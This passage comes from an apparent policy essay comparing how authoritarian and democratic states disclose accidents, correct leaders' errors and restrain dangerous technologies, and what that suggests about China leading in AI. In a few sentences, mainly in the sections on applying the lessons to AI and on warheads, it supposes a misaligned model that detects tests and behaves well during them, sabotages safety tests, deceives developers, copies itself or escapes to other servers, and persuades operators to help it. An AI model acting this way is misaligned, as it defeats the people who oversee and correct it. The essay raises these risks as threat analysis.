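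| Fukushima, 2011 | TEPCO managers | 5 months for the tsunami estimate | Press, official inquiries | New regulator |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Boeing staff | About 2 weeks after the first crash | Crash investigation | Second sensor, new certification law |

### How well the thesis holds up

Drexel and Kelley argue that authoritarian states are "far more prone to systemic missteps" that make an initial accident worse. The table supports this, but it has only eleven hand-picked cases. The median of the longest delays in each row is about seven years for the six authoritarian cases and five months for the five democratic ones. Plokhy has also written a history of six nuclear accidents, four of them in democracies. He told the New Statesman (2022) that people living near an accident have a much better chance of protecting themselves in a democracy.

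Some of the difference comes from military secrecy. Kyshtym, Sverdlovsk and Windscale all involved weapons programs, and in each case the government hid important facts for more than a decade. Without these cases, the medians fall to about 11 months for the authoritarian states and three months for the democracies. A democracy that ran its most advanced AI as a secret military project would give up much of its advantage.

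In these cases, democracies were better at exposing failures after an accident than at acting on warnings before it. At Three Mile Island, Fukushima, NASA and Boeing, as at Chernobyl, people inside the organization knew of the danger, but it was not fixed in time. The press, courts and official inquiries exposed these failures quickly, but only after the accidents. This matters for loss of control because there may be no opportunity to investigate afterward.

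The thesis also holds that censorship produces "disaster amnesia," which keeps China from learning from accidents. This is partly true. The reforms made after SARS failed in Wuhan, but China changed its dam standards after Banqiao and the Soviet Union repaired its reactors after Chernobyl, although both governments withheld information from the public. Engineers can learn from a disaster that newspapers are forbidden to discuss, as long as the state tells them about it. But the public cannot press for further changes, and a problem that embarrasses the leadership may go unrepaired.

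*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects to how people use such arguments. Citing Drexel and Kelley among others, it argues that talk of a race with China serves to justify abandoning established safety standards in the United States. Drexel and Kelley's essay instead urges American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety work. Carelessness among Chinese developers would be a reason to worry about Chinese AI, but it would not make a careless American system any safer.

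### Accidents nobody has heard of

Historians can study a concealed accident only after the concealment has failed. Suppose an open country and a secretive one each have 20 serious accidents, and 18 become known in the open country but only 6 in the secretive one. Counting known accidents would make the secretive country look three times as safe, and so better at preventing accidents than it is. If the six were also the largest, because large accidents are harder to hide, its accidents would look unusually deadly, and the country would seem worse at containing them than it is.

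Accidents that are still secret also distort the delays in the table, because they have no disclosure date and cannot be counted in the median. The true median is probably longer for authoritarian states, and for democracies too, since they also classify military accidents.

Soviet records give some idea of how much a state can hide. Savranskaya reports that the Politburo heard in July 1986 of 1,042 emergency shutdowns at the country's power plants during the previous five-year plan, 381 of them at RBMK stations. Most were probably minor. The Soviet Union had been advertising its reactors' safety abroad. Quillette's *Chernobyl Forty Years On* (2026) reports that in February 1986 an English-language Soviet magazine put the odds of a serious accident at Chernobyl at "one in 10,000 years."

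Secrecy can also hide successes. If an official in Beijing heard about a dangerous factory and closed it before anything happened, he might have no reason to publicize it. A list of known disasters therefore doesn't show how often internal reporting works in authoritarian states, and the absence of known AI disasters in China is weak evidence that its laboratories are safe.

### From reactors to AI

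Three conditions at Chernobyl could easily recur in AI. First, few people outside the institutes that had designed and promoted the RBMK reactor could judge it, just as few people outside the leading developers can judge a frontier model. Anatoly Aleksandrov, the physicist who championed the RBMK, had assured officials that it was no more dangerous than a samovar, a Russian tea urn. Second, secrecy had spread from the weapons program to civilian nuclear power. Third, the reactor was a source of national pride, as a world-leading AI model would be.

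Boeing's software resembles AI more closely than the RBMK reactor does, because pilots had to deal with an automated system whose powers nobody had explained to them. But neither could tell when someone was testing it. Engineers found the reactor's rod effect by measuring it, whereas a misaligned model might detect a test and behave well until it was over, in which case even an honest engineer might have nothing to report.

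The biggest difference between these accidents and an AI failure is what outsiders can detect. Sweden measured the dust from Chernobyl without Soviet cooperation, and researchers could still map the Sverdlovsk deaths more than a decade later. If a model sabotaged its safety tests inside a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco, foreign instruments would detect nothing, and the only evidence might be computer logs, which the developer could delete.

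Faults in open-weight models are harder to conceal, because researchers anywhere can look for them. But a developer's unreleased models may be more capable, and outsiders can't examine those. An AI system that escaped onto foreign servers might also leave traces there, but by then its developer would already be losing control of it.

Without physical evidence, the world would depend more on people like the pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Jiang in Beijing and whoever leaked the notices in Wuhan. Jiang and the Wuhan leaker got the truth out under authoritarian rule, but only after people had fallen ill. The pathologists could only preserve their evidence and publish it after the Soviet Union had collapsed. All of them had evidence that others could understand, such as tissue samples or hospital patient counts. An AI engineer with a few suspicious logs would find it harder to convince anyone, and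 his employer could explain the logs away more easily.

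## One-man rule and large policy errors

Political scientists generally expect one-man rule to produce larger mistakes and to correct them less often. For example, an engineer who wants China to stop a dangerous AI project has to convince someone with the power to stop it. In a party regime with a working collective leadership, any of several powerful people might take up the engineer's case, but in a personalist regime only the ruler's opinion counts.

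### Measuring one-man rule

In 1999 the political scientist Barbara Geddes sorted autocracies into types, including personalist, and gave each regime a single label for as long as it lasted. Critics objected that a party regime can gradually become a personalist one. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz later built an index of personalism on which a regime's score can change every year. The index rests on eight yes-or-no questions, as Escribà-Folch and Timoneda explain in *Personalism in Dictatorships*. Four concern the government and ruling party, such as whether the leader controls appointments to the party's top committee. The other four concern the security forces, such as whether he has created a guard loyal to himself.

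The scoring resembles an exam with easy and hard questions. The model assumes that a leader with personal power θ has taken a given step with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b))),

where b is the level of power at which half of leaders have taken the step, and a is how sharply the step separates strong leaders from weak ones. A leader who has done things that only very powerful leaders do gets a high score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

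Other researchers measure personalism differently, and the measures agree poorly. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) compared six measures and found that most correlations between them were around 0.2. By comparison, measures of whether a country is an autocracy at all correlate at 0.73 or more. The six measures even differ on whether China was personalist under Mao Zedong, so any finding about personalist regimes depends partly on which measure the researcher used.

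### Why the errors should be larger

Frightened officials and ministers chosen for loyalty are two reasons to expect worse decisions from a ruler whom nobody can check. A third is that he has no colleagues whose mistakes might cancel out his own. Suppose each leader misjudges a policy by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If n leaders average their opinions, and any two leaders' errors have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the group's error is

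√(r + (1 − r) / n).

The Politburo Standing Committee, China's top committee, has seven members. If their errors were independent, their average error would have a standard deviation of 0.38, compared with 1 for a single leader. An error larger than 2, which a single leader makes about 5% of the time, would almost never happen. If the members all owed their careers to the same man and thought like him, the correlation between their errors might be 0.8. The standard deviation would then be 0.91, and errors larger than 2 would still happen about 3% of the time, so a committee of loyalists is hardly better than one man. Averaging also removes unusually good decisions, such as those of a leader who sees a danger that his colleagues miss.

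Mistakes should also last longer under one-man rule. If a ruler has a 10% chance each year of admitting an error, the error lasts ten years on average. If his colleagues also have a 10% chance each year of replacing him with someone who will correct it, the average falls to a little over five years.

### Wars and nuclear weapons

In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks tested whether unchecked dictators make worse decisions about war. She sorted autocracies by whether other members of the elite could remove the leader and whether the leader was a civilian or an officer. She called civilian regimes with removable leaders "machines," and leaders the elite could not remove "bosses" if they were civilians and "strongmen" if they were officers. According to a set of reviews of the book (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, 2016),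 she found that bosses and strongmen start more military disputes than democracies and lose more of their wars, yet are more likely to stay in power after a defeat. Machines start disputes no more often than democracies and win wars as often.

The reviewers doubted the explanation. Downes pointed out that a civilian leader may also fear his generals, who might remove him for being too cautious. Alex Weisiger suggested that a factor outside the theory, such as communist ideology, might explain the pattern. Weeks generally classifies China after 1976 as a machine, which would make it about as careful as a democracy, but that classification is right only if the party elite can still remove the leader.

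One-man rule may also make a state more likely to seek dangerous technology. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argued that personalist dictators are especially likely to see nuclear weapons as protection for their regimes, and that fewer people can stop them from pursuing these weapons. Earlier studies had found that the form of government made little difference to whether a state pursued nuclear weapons, but Way and Weeks argued that those studies were wrong to treat all dictatorships alike.

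Personalist leaders are more likely to start a nuclear weapons program and less likely to finish it, a pattern that Scott Sagan and Vipin Narang have called the "personalist paradox," according to McDermott (2023) in *Psychology, Leaders and New Deterrence Dilemmas*. Hymans reports in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects begun since 1970 have failed for good. He blames rulers in developing countries for undermining the professionalism of their own scientists. His contrasting case is Mao's China, where Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organizer, had the freedom to run the program and tested a device after about half a decade, according to a Carnegie Endowment review (2013).

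If AI follows the same pattern, an autocracy whose ruler interferes with its engineers is unlikely to lead the world in it. One that did lead would probably have a ruler who had left the engineers fairly free, as Mao left Nie. The danger would come later, if their success convinced him that AI was too important to leave to them.

### What happens when leaders die

Poor growth can bring a leader down, so when growth changes around the same time as the leader, it is hard to tell which caused the other. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after, then ranked the change against changes at other times in the same country. The ranks would be evenly spread if leaders made no difference, but unusually large changes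 were too common to be chance.

The effect came from the autocracies, where a leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Growth did not generally rise or fall after a leader's death, because some of the leaders who died had been good for growth and others bad. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterward.

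China is an awkward example, however, because Jones and Olken found strong effects in autocracies without political parties and none in those with them. Mao overrode a party of millions, so the existence of a party is evidently a poor guide to whether it can restrain its leader. The comparison is weak in any case because each group includes so few leaders' deaths.

If individual rulers matter more in autocracies, economic results there should also vary more. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, found that they do. He calculated average yearly growth in income per person for each country and decade from 1790. The standard deviation was 3.2 percentage points among autocracies and 2.1 among democracies. Growth at the 10th percentile was -1.6% a year for autocracies and slightly above zero for democracies. *The autocratic gamble* also reports greater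 variation in long-term growth among autocracies, even when it excludes richer countries.

Some of this variation has other causes, such as oil and geography. When Knutsen compared each country only with itself over time, the link between autocracy and unstable growth weakened, and with one of his two measures of democracy it was no longer statistically significant. It is also unclear how much one-man rule contributes. Blattman and colleagues found that personalist regimes grew significantly more slowly than other autocracies on only two of their six measures, which did not include the Geddes, Wright and Frantz index. But whenever autocracies did worse than democracies, personalist regimes accounted for the gap.

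### The Great Leap Forward

China's worst famine shows how a large error can survive in a government full of people who could see it. In 1958 Mao merged China's farms into huge communes and sent millions of peasants to make steel. Provincial leaders competed to report record harvests, and the government announced 375 million tons of grain for the year, nearly twice the real figure of about 200 million. The inflated reports let the state take too much grain. For example, a village that owes a quarter of its harvest, grows 100 tons and reports 200 has to hand over 50 tons, which leaves it with 50 instead of 75. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tons, but the state collected more grain than the year before.

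Mao knew by early 1959 that many reports were false, and he had begun to moderate the Great Leap. At a party meeting at Lushan that July, the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap in a private letter to Mao. Mao treated the criticism as disloyalty. He had the letter copied for everyone there, then dismissed Peng and started a campaign against people who shared Peng's opinions. Local officials went back to exaggerating, and the worst year of the famine followed. The leadership abandoned the main policies only in late 1960 and 1961.

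Ambitious subordinates can make a ruler's error worse, as some provincial leaders did under Mao. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), James Kung and Shuo Chen compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who had more to gain from a promotion. The alternates took about 3 percentage points more of the harvest, and more people died in their provinces.

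In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that more people died in regions that produced more food per person. They attribute this to grain quotas that the government set in advance and could not adjust to actual harvests, because it had no reliable way to check what local officials reported. For example, if each person needs 180 kilograms of grain and the state takes everything it expects a region to produce beyond that, a rich region expected to produce 300 kilograms per person owes 120, and a poor one expected to produce 200 owes 20. If both harvests fall by a fifth, the rich region grows 240 and keeps 120, while the poor one grows 160 and keeps 140. In their account, the famine could have happened without exaggerated harvest reports, because the government would also have ignored true reports of shortage.

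### Lysenko and Soviet biology

Mao's instructions to plow deeply and plant seedlings close together came partly from the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and claimed that crops could pass on traits they acquired from their surroundings. Stalin publicly applauded Lysenko in 1935, and Lysenko became head of the national academy of agricultural sciences in 1938. The police arrested his best-known opponent, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and Vavilov died in prison in 1943. In 1948 Stalin personally edited a report by Lysenko condemning genetics, and Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved it. Universities then stopped teaching genetics and dismissed many of the biologists who defended it.

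The error outlived Stalin because his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, also liked Lysenko. It ended only after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and Lysenko lost his institute the next year. Weeks classes Stalin as a boss and Khrushchev's Soviet Union as a machine, in which colleagues could dismiss the leader and so end his mistakes. They removed Khrushchev for many reasons, however, and biology was a minor one.

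In 1949 Soviet officials were planning a similar campaign against relativity and quantum mechanics, but the leadership canceled it, reportedly after the scientist in charge of the atomic bomb explained that the weapon depended on both theories. A ruler can easily tell whether a bomb works, but would find it harder to judge between two groups of AI researchers who disagreed about whether a model was safe, especially if the model performed well either way. In that respect AI safety is closer to Soviet biology than to Soviet physics, and a favored scientist with a reassuring theory could do great harm.

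### The end of zero-COVID

China's zero-COVID policy of mass testing, quarantine and closed borders began as a success, and Xi Jinping associated himself closely with it. The Omicron variant spread much faster, which made the policy more burdensome. In the spring of 2022, the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. That May, the Standing Committee told officials to fight any expression of doubt about the policy, and when the head of the World Health Organization called it unsustainable, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media.

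In November the government relaxed some rules. Late that month, a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for trapping the victims. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and on December 7 the government dropped most of its restrictions. It was winter, and only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster shot. The wave that followed caused the estimated 1.87 million excess deaths mentioned earlier.

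New Zealand had also kept the virus out, but it began to abandon that goal in October 2021 and had fully vaccinated over 90% of people aged 12 and older before its first large wave. The comparison is imperfect, since New Zealand is small and rich. But China had an extra year to vaccinate its old people, and it put much of its effort into testing and quarantine instead. Because nobody was allowed to question the policy, officials could not easily prepare for its end.

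This case is the closest of the three to AI policy, because the ruler erred by being too cautious. It shows that Beijing will accept enormous losses to prevent a disaster if its leader is convinced of the danger. A Chinese halt to advanced AI might be just as strict and end just as suddenly, and the country would be no safer afterward unless its researchers had used the time to learn how to control such systems.

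### How personalist is Xi's China?

In March 2018, shortly after China removed the limit on presidential terms, Frantz, Wright and Andrea Kendall-Taylor applied the index to Xi in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?* They concluded that he had not crossed the threshold into personalist dictatorship but was moving closer. He had risen through an established party where competence still counted for promotion. Some of the answers have since changed.

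| Question in the index | Xi's China |
|---|---|
| Does high office depend on personal loyalty? | Yes |
| Has he created a new ruling party? | No |
| Does he control appointments to the party's top committee? | Yes, most clearly since 2022 |
| Is that committee absent or a rubber stamp? | Disputed |
| Does he personally control the security services? | Largely |
| Does he promote loyal officers or force out others? | Yes |
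| Has he created a paramilitary force or guard of his own? | No |
| Does he imprison or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial? | Partly, since many of those purged were his own appointees |

The largest change has been in the army. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a long-serving vice-chairman whom many observers had considered Xi's closest military ally, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Of the seven men named to the commission in 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, its head of discipline, had survived the purges.

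Scholars now mostly describe Xi as a personalist ruler or something close to one. Wen, in *The Personalist Republic of China*, argues that loyalty to him matters more than rules on retirement age and job rotation or collective decisions in the Standing Committee. Blattman and his co-authors write that he has systematically removed institutional checks. The party still has about 100 million members and its own procedures, and it could regain influence under a weaker successor. But nobody in the party has visibly stopped Xi from doing anything important in recent years. His purges of generals suggest he misjudged many of those he promoted, and they give the remaining generals good reason to tell him what he wants to hear.

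### One man's opinion of AI

If China led in AI under such a ruler, much would depend on whether he personally took misalignment seriously. This makes the outcome harder to predict but does not by itself make disaster more likely. Keeping the same ruler for a long time can even help when a disaster can happen only once.

Suppose that half of all leaders are careful and run no risk of losing control of AI, while the other half are reckless and have a 50% chance of losing it in each five-year term. An autocrat who rules for 20 years is certain to keep control if he is careful, and has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance if he is reckless. The autocracy's overall chance of keeping control is therefore 53%. A democracy that chooses a new leader every term has a 75% chance of keeping control in each term, but only a 0.75⁴, or 32%, chance of keeping it through all four, because every new leader might be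 reckless.

If courts, legislators and the press halve the danger from a reckless elected leader, the democracy's chance of avoiding disaster rises to 87.5% per term. Its chance over 20 years rises to 59%, slightly better than the autocracy's. In this example, the democracy's advantage comes from its checks on a bad leader, and without them changing leaders is a disadvantage. The example leaves out learning, though. A new leader may correct a predecessor's mistake after a near miss, as Khrushchev's successors did with Lysenko, while an aging autocrat may grow more attached to his own mistakes.

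A few advisers could convince an autocrat that losing control of AI is a real danger, or that it isn't. If they convinced him it wasn't, worried scientists would have nobody else to appeal to.

### Presidents and founders

Elected leaders can have similar freedom over AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Neither president needed a vote in Congress. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright built an index of personalism for the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020 in *Personalism in Democracies* (2021), and *How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies* (2021) reports that personalism has risen in recent years. Jones and Olken's finding that democratic leaders barely affect growth is not very reassuring here,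 because growth depends on millions of people's decisions, while AI policy may depend on a few orders from one leader.

The heads of some AI companies also answer to almost nobody. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot remove him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Chinese founders may be just as dominant inside their companies, but the state can overrule them. In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock listing of Jack Ma's company Ant Group days before it was due.

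Several people with this kind of freedom can be more dangerous than one. If five founders can each release a dangerous system on their own, and each has an independent 20% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 67%. If a single ruler controlled all five companies and was no more likely to be reckless than each founder, the chance would be 20%. An American government could also restrain a reckless founder, but it would need an existing law that allowed it or a president willing to act without one.

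## China's record of restraint with nuclear weapons and other technologies

When China tested its first atomic bomb, on October 16, 1964, it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and it still makes that promise. Mao's opinions also kept its arsenal small, and for decades China built far fewer weapons than it could have. This is the best evidence that an authoritarian Chinese government can show restraint with a dangerous technology while its rivals build up faster, but whether it would do the same with AI depends on the reasons for its nuclear restraint.

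### Few weapons, stored apart from their missiles

According to M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros's *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), China probably had about 75 warheads ten years after its first nuclear test and 151 in 1985, when the American and Soviet arsenals were more than fifty times larger. Its first missiles that could reach Washington or Moscow entered service in the early 1980s, and a decade later it reportedly had only four of them. These missiles took so long to fuel that an enemy could have destroyed them on the ground. China had no system to warn of a missile attack, and its only missile submarine never went on patrol before its refit in the mid-1990s.

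China also keeps nearly all its warheads away from its missiles. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, describes a central depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi province. Warheads may leave it only when the Central Military Commission and the Politburo order a higher state of alert. There is usually a tradeoff between negative control (the ability to prevent an unauthorized launch) and positive control (the ability to launch when ordered), since a warhead in a mountain is safe from a rogue officer but slow to use. Cunningham finds that China's leaders have prioritized strict control, even when it made their weapons less likely to survive an attack.

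The United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of warheads ready to launch at short notice because each feared a surprise attack. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American military records to show how dangerous this was. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the takeoff signal instead, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. In 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an American early-warning radar in Greenland. In 1979, the air-defense command's screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system.

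Accidents like these cannot easily start a war if the warheads are in a depot. According to Cunningham, the only known incident involving China's nuclear command system is an alert of its first nuclear units during the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union. But there may have been others, since China's records remain closed, unlike the American records Sagan could read.

The known events of the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, are alarming. In October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own inhabited territory as a test. In 1967 the military commander of Xinjiang, where China tested its bombs, reportedly threatened to seize the test site. In 1968 members of a political faction beat the missile engineer Yao Tongbin to death. China was fortunate to have so few nuclear weapons at the time, because a large arsenal spread among feuding commanders would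 have been much more dangerous.

The form of government explains little of the difference between China and the superpowers. The Soviet Union was also a one-party state, and it built the largest arsenal in history, with about 40,000 warheads at its peak. India, a democracy, also has a no-first-use policy and long kept its warheads apart from its missiles. In 1985, Britain and France each had roughly twice as many warheads as China, but still far fewer than either superpower.

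### Why China held back

Fravel and Medeiros attribute China's small arsenal largely to its leaders' beliefs. Mao and his successor Deng Xiaoping thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring a nuclear attack and resisting nuclear blackmail. Mao reportedly said in 1967 that once he had six atomic bombs, nobody could bomb his cities. In 1978 Deng told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing the weapons when it had the power to strike back. Fravel and Medeiros call this approach assured retaliation, which requires only that a few weapons survive a first strike and do more damage than the enemy would accept.

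A simple calculation shows why a government with this aim might stop early. Suppose each missile has a 10% chance of surviving an attack and reaching its target. With n missiles, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

Twenty missiles give an 88% chance and 40 give 98.5%. Another 40 would add only about 1.5 percentage points, so a leader who believes no enemy would risk losing even one city has little reason to build them.

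Another explanation is that China could not have done much more. The Cultural Revolution nearly halted military research, and by 1969 the army's main research academy had lost 70% of its authorized staff. The army probably made its first systematic study of how to use nuclear weapons only in the mid-1980s. Fravel and Medeiros agree that such constraints held back China's nuclear strategy, but note that China had enough nuclear material for a larger arsenal. They add that the same beliefs continued to shape policy after the early 1980s, when money and expertise became available. Later events partly support them. The Chinese economy grew more than tenfold between 1990 and 2020, yet in 2020 the Pentagon still put the stockpile in the low 200s of warheads.

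The Communist Party's wish to control its own army is a third possible reason. China probably now has technical locks on its warheads, which, as Cunningham notes, should have made it unnecessary to store them separately from its missiles. China continued to store them separately even though this makes it easier for an enemy to disarm it with a first strike. Cunningham finds no evidence that China's leaders have given officers permission to launch if the leadership is killed.

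These explanations are compatible. The party's desire for control explains why the warheads are in a mountain but not why there were so few of them, which Mao's and Deng's beliefs explain better.

### Silos and early warning

*Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief by Cunningham and Fravel, predicted that China was unlikely to expand its nuclear force dramatically. Five years later China began building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts.

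The Federation of American Scientists publishes the most detailed public estimates of China's nuclear arsenal. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by its researchers Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), estimates a stockpile of about 620 warheads and counts about 350 new silos. The Pentagon's 2025 report put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and predicted more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It also said China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos, although Kristensen and colleagues have found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. The Pentagon once projected 1,500 warheads for 2035, which would still be less than half of the current American stockpile.

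Chinese leaders may be expanding the arsenal without having changed their beliefs. Chinese analysts worry that new American weapons could undermine their country's ability to retaliate. If each of twenty missiles has a 10% chance of getting through, there is an 88% chance that at least one does. If the new weapons cut each missile's chance to 2%, that figure falls to 33%, and China would need about 104 missiles to restore it to 88%. Deng said in 1981 that China would have more nuclear weapons if others had more. A government that still believed in assured retaliation could therefore build five times as many missiles, so knowing that China's leaders hold this belief is not enough to predict how many weapons they will want.

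China's warhead storage practices have changed less than the size of its arsenal. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that China had perhaps up to 34 warheads deployed with its forces in January 2026. Worldwide, 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high alert, nearly all American or Russian.

The Pentagon believes China intends to adopt launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. By early 2025 China probably had five early-warning satellites. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. Kristensen and colleagues do not think this proves a change of policy. They add that Xi's purges of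 senior officers make him less likely to hand warheads to the military in peacetime.

Launch on warning would sacrifice much of the safety that China has gained by waiting. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any given day is one in a million, and that the sensors would certainly detect it but also give a convincing false alarm on one day in 10,000. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is about

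0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) = 1%.

A country that waits for a nuclear explosion before it retaliates will not start a war over a false alarm, but one that has to decide whether to retaliate within minutes of a warning might.

In early 2024 American officials disclosed an intelligence assessment that corruption had left some of the new silos with lids that would not open properly. The Pentagon thinks the corruption investigation that followed probably led to repairs. Even so, close control over nuclear weapons evidently did not guarantee that China's leaders knew whether the weapons worked, and the same could be true of an AI system under Beijing's direct control.

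In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement was welcome but required little of either man. It included no inspections, and Xi already reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the top leadership. Kristensen and Korda write that AI's main role in nuclear command systems is assumed to be support work such as maintenance and training, although governments keep these systems so secret that outsiders cannot be sure.

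### From warheads to AI

If China's restraint came from its leaders' beliefs, its policy on AI would depend on what Xi thinks AI is for. Mao and Deng saw very few uses for nuclear weapons. The Chinese government wants AI in factories, hospitals, schools and the army, so there is no obvious point at which it would have enough. Xi might still come to see some kinds of AI as too dangerous to build. If he did, few officials would dare to question him, much as Mao's and Deng's views on nuclear weapons went unchallenged for decades.

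If China was restrained only because it lacked money and expertise, there is little reason to expect restraint from a China that led the world in AI, because it would have both.

Of the three explanations, the party's desire for control gives the most reason for hope. It suggests that China's leaders would strictly limit who could run the most powerful systems, especially in the army, even if that weakened their forces. They would also have Harari's reason to fear a system that nobody could control. But the same desire for control could lead them to replace soldiers with machines, as Horowitz predicts.

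China was slow to deploy nuclear weapons, but it kept working on better ones and carried out 45 tests by 1996. A similar policy on AI would mean developing very capable systems but limiting their use. Limiting use would help much less with AI than with nuclear weapons, because a misaligned model could deceive its developers or copy itself to other computers during testing.

China also gave up little by showing restraint with nuclear weapons. A warhead deters an enemy even in storage, and the first few missiles that could survive an attack gave China most of the security it wanted. An AI system is useful only while it is running, and a more capable model can continue to bring in money and military advantages. A government that holds back on AI therefore gives up economic growth, and perhaps its lead.

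Warheads are also much easier to guard than a misaligned AI system. The soldiers at the depot in Shaanxi only have to keep people away from the warheads. The operators of a misaligned AI system would have to keep thieves out and also prevent the system from escaping, while it might be looking for flaws in their security or trying to persuade one of them to help it.

### Curbs on civilian technologies

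Civilian technologies resemble AI more closely in one respect, because businesses lose money when the state restricts them. Beijing has imposed several such restrictions, some within days.

| Technology | What prompted the action | First major national action | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Fukushima accident, March 2011 | Halt to approvals of new plants after 5 days | Approvals resumed after 19 months, for coastal sites only |
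| Gene-edited babies | He Jiankui's announcement, November 2018 | Suspension of his work within days | He went to prison, and a criminal ban followed in 2021 |
| Internet companies | Market power, financial risk, Jack Ma's criticism of regulators | Halt to Ant's stock listing, November 2020 | The campaign eased from 2022 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Financial risk and energy use | Crackdown from May 2021 | Some mining returned in secret |
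| Assisted driving | Fatal Xiaomi crash, March 2025 | Limits on advertising and software updates after 18 days | Stricter standards, but also permits for more automated cars |

Beijing usually acted quickly once a problem was public, but it had often missed or tolerated the problem until then. Chinese guidelines already prohibited He Jiankui's experiment, yet nobody stopped him before the twins were born, and the world learned of it from journalists and from He himself. China's planning agency proposed phasing out cryptocurrency mining in April 2019 but dropped the idea that November, 18 months before the crackdown. Democracies can also act fast after an accident. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to the American company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later.

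The case of nuclear power is encouraging because China stopped approving new reactors after an accident in another country, even though its own reactors had not failed and its demand for electricity was growing quickly. A serious AI accident in the United States might prompt a similar halt in China. But if China led in AI, it would be more likely to have the first such accident itself.

How long the curbs lasted depended largely on their economic cost. The ban on gene-edited babies has survived, and few businesses depend on making them. The campaign against internet companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off their market value, and the government began to relax it in 2022 as the economy slowed. In February 2025 Xi shook hands with Jack Ma at a televised meeting with entrepreneurs. Officials stopped carmakers from exaggerating what their assisted-driving systems could do, but still wanted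 the technology to succeed, and in December 2025 they approved two models that could drive themselves under limited conditions. AI would be much more expensive to give up than any of these technologies, so a halt might be hard to sustain without a continuing fear of disaster.

The ban on cryptocurrency mining is a useful test of whether people obey such bans, because miners, like AI developers, need many computers and a lot of electricity. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from 46% in April 2021 to zero in July, then jumped to about 22% in September. The jump most likely occurred because many miners had never stopped and had only disguised their locations for a while. Training a leading AI model is harder to hide than a small mine because it takes far more computing power in one place. But a ban on running existing models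 would be about as hard to enforce as the ban on mining.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

China has managed safety well in some industries where accidents can kill hundreds of people. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which supports his research, that China had a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, a finding that puzzled him. Chinese airlines went more than eleven years without a fatal passenger crash before a China Eastern jet crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people. Three years later, investigators had not published a final report.

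Learning from other countries probably contributed to this record. China bought most of its airliners from Boeing and Airbus and many of its early reactors from France, Russia and the United States, and its regulators learned from foreign ones. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), a former director of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn. A country that leads in AI has no more advanced country to learn from.

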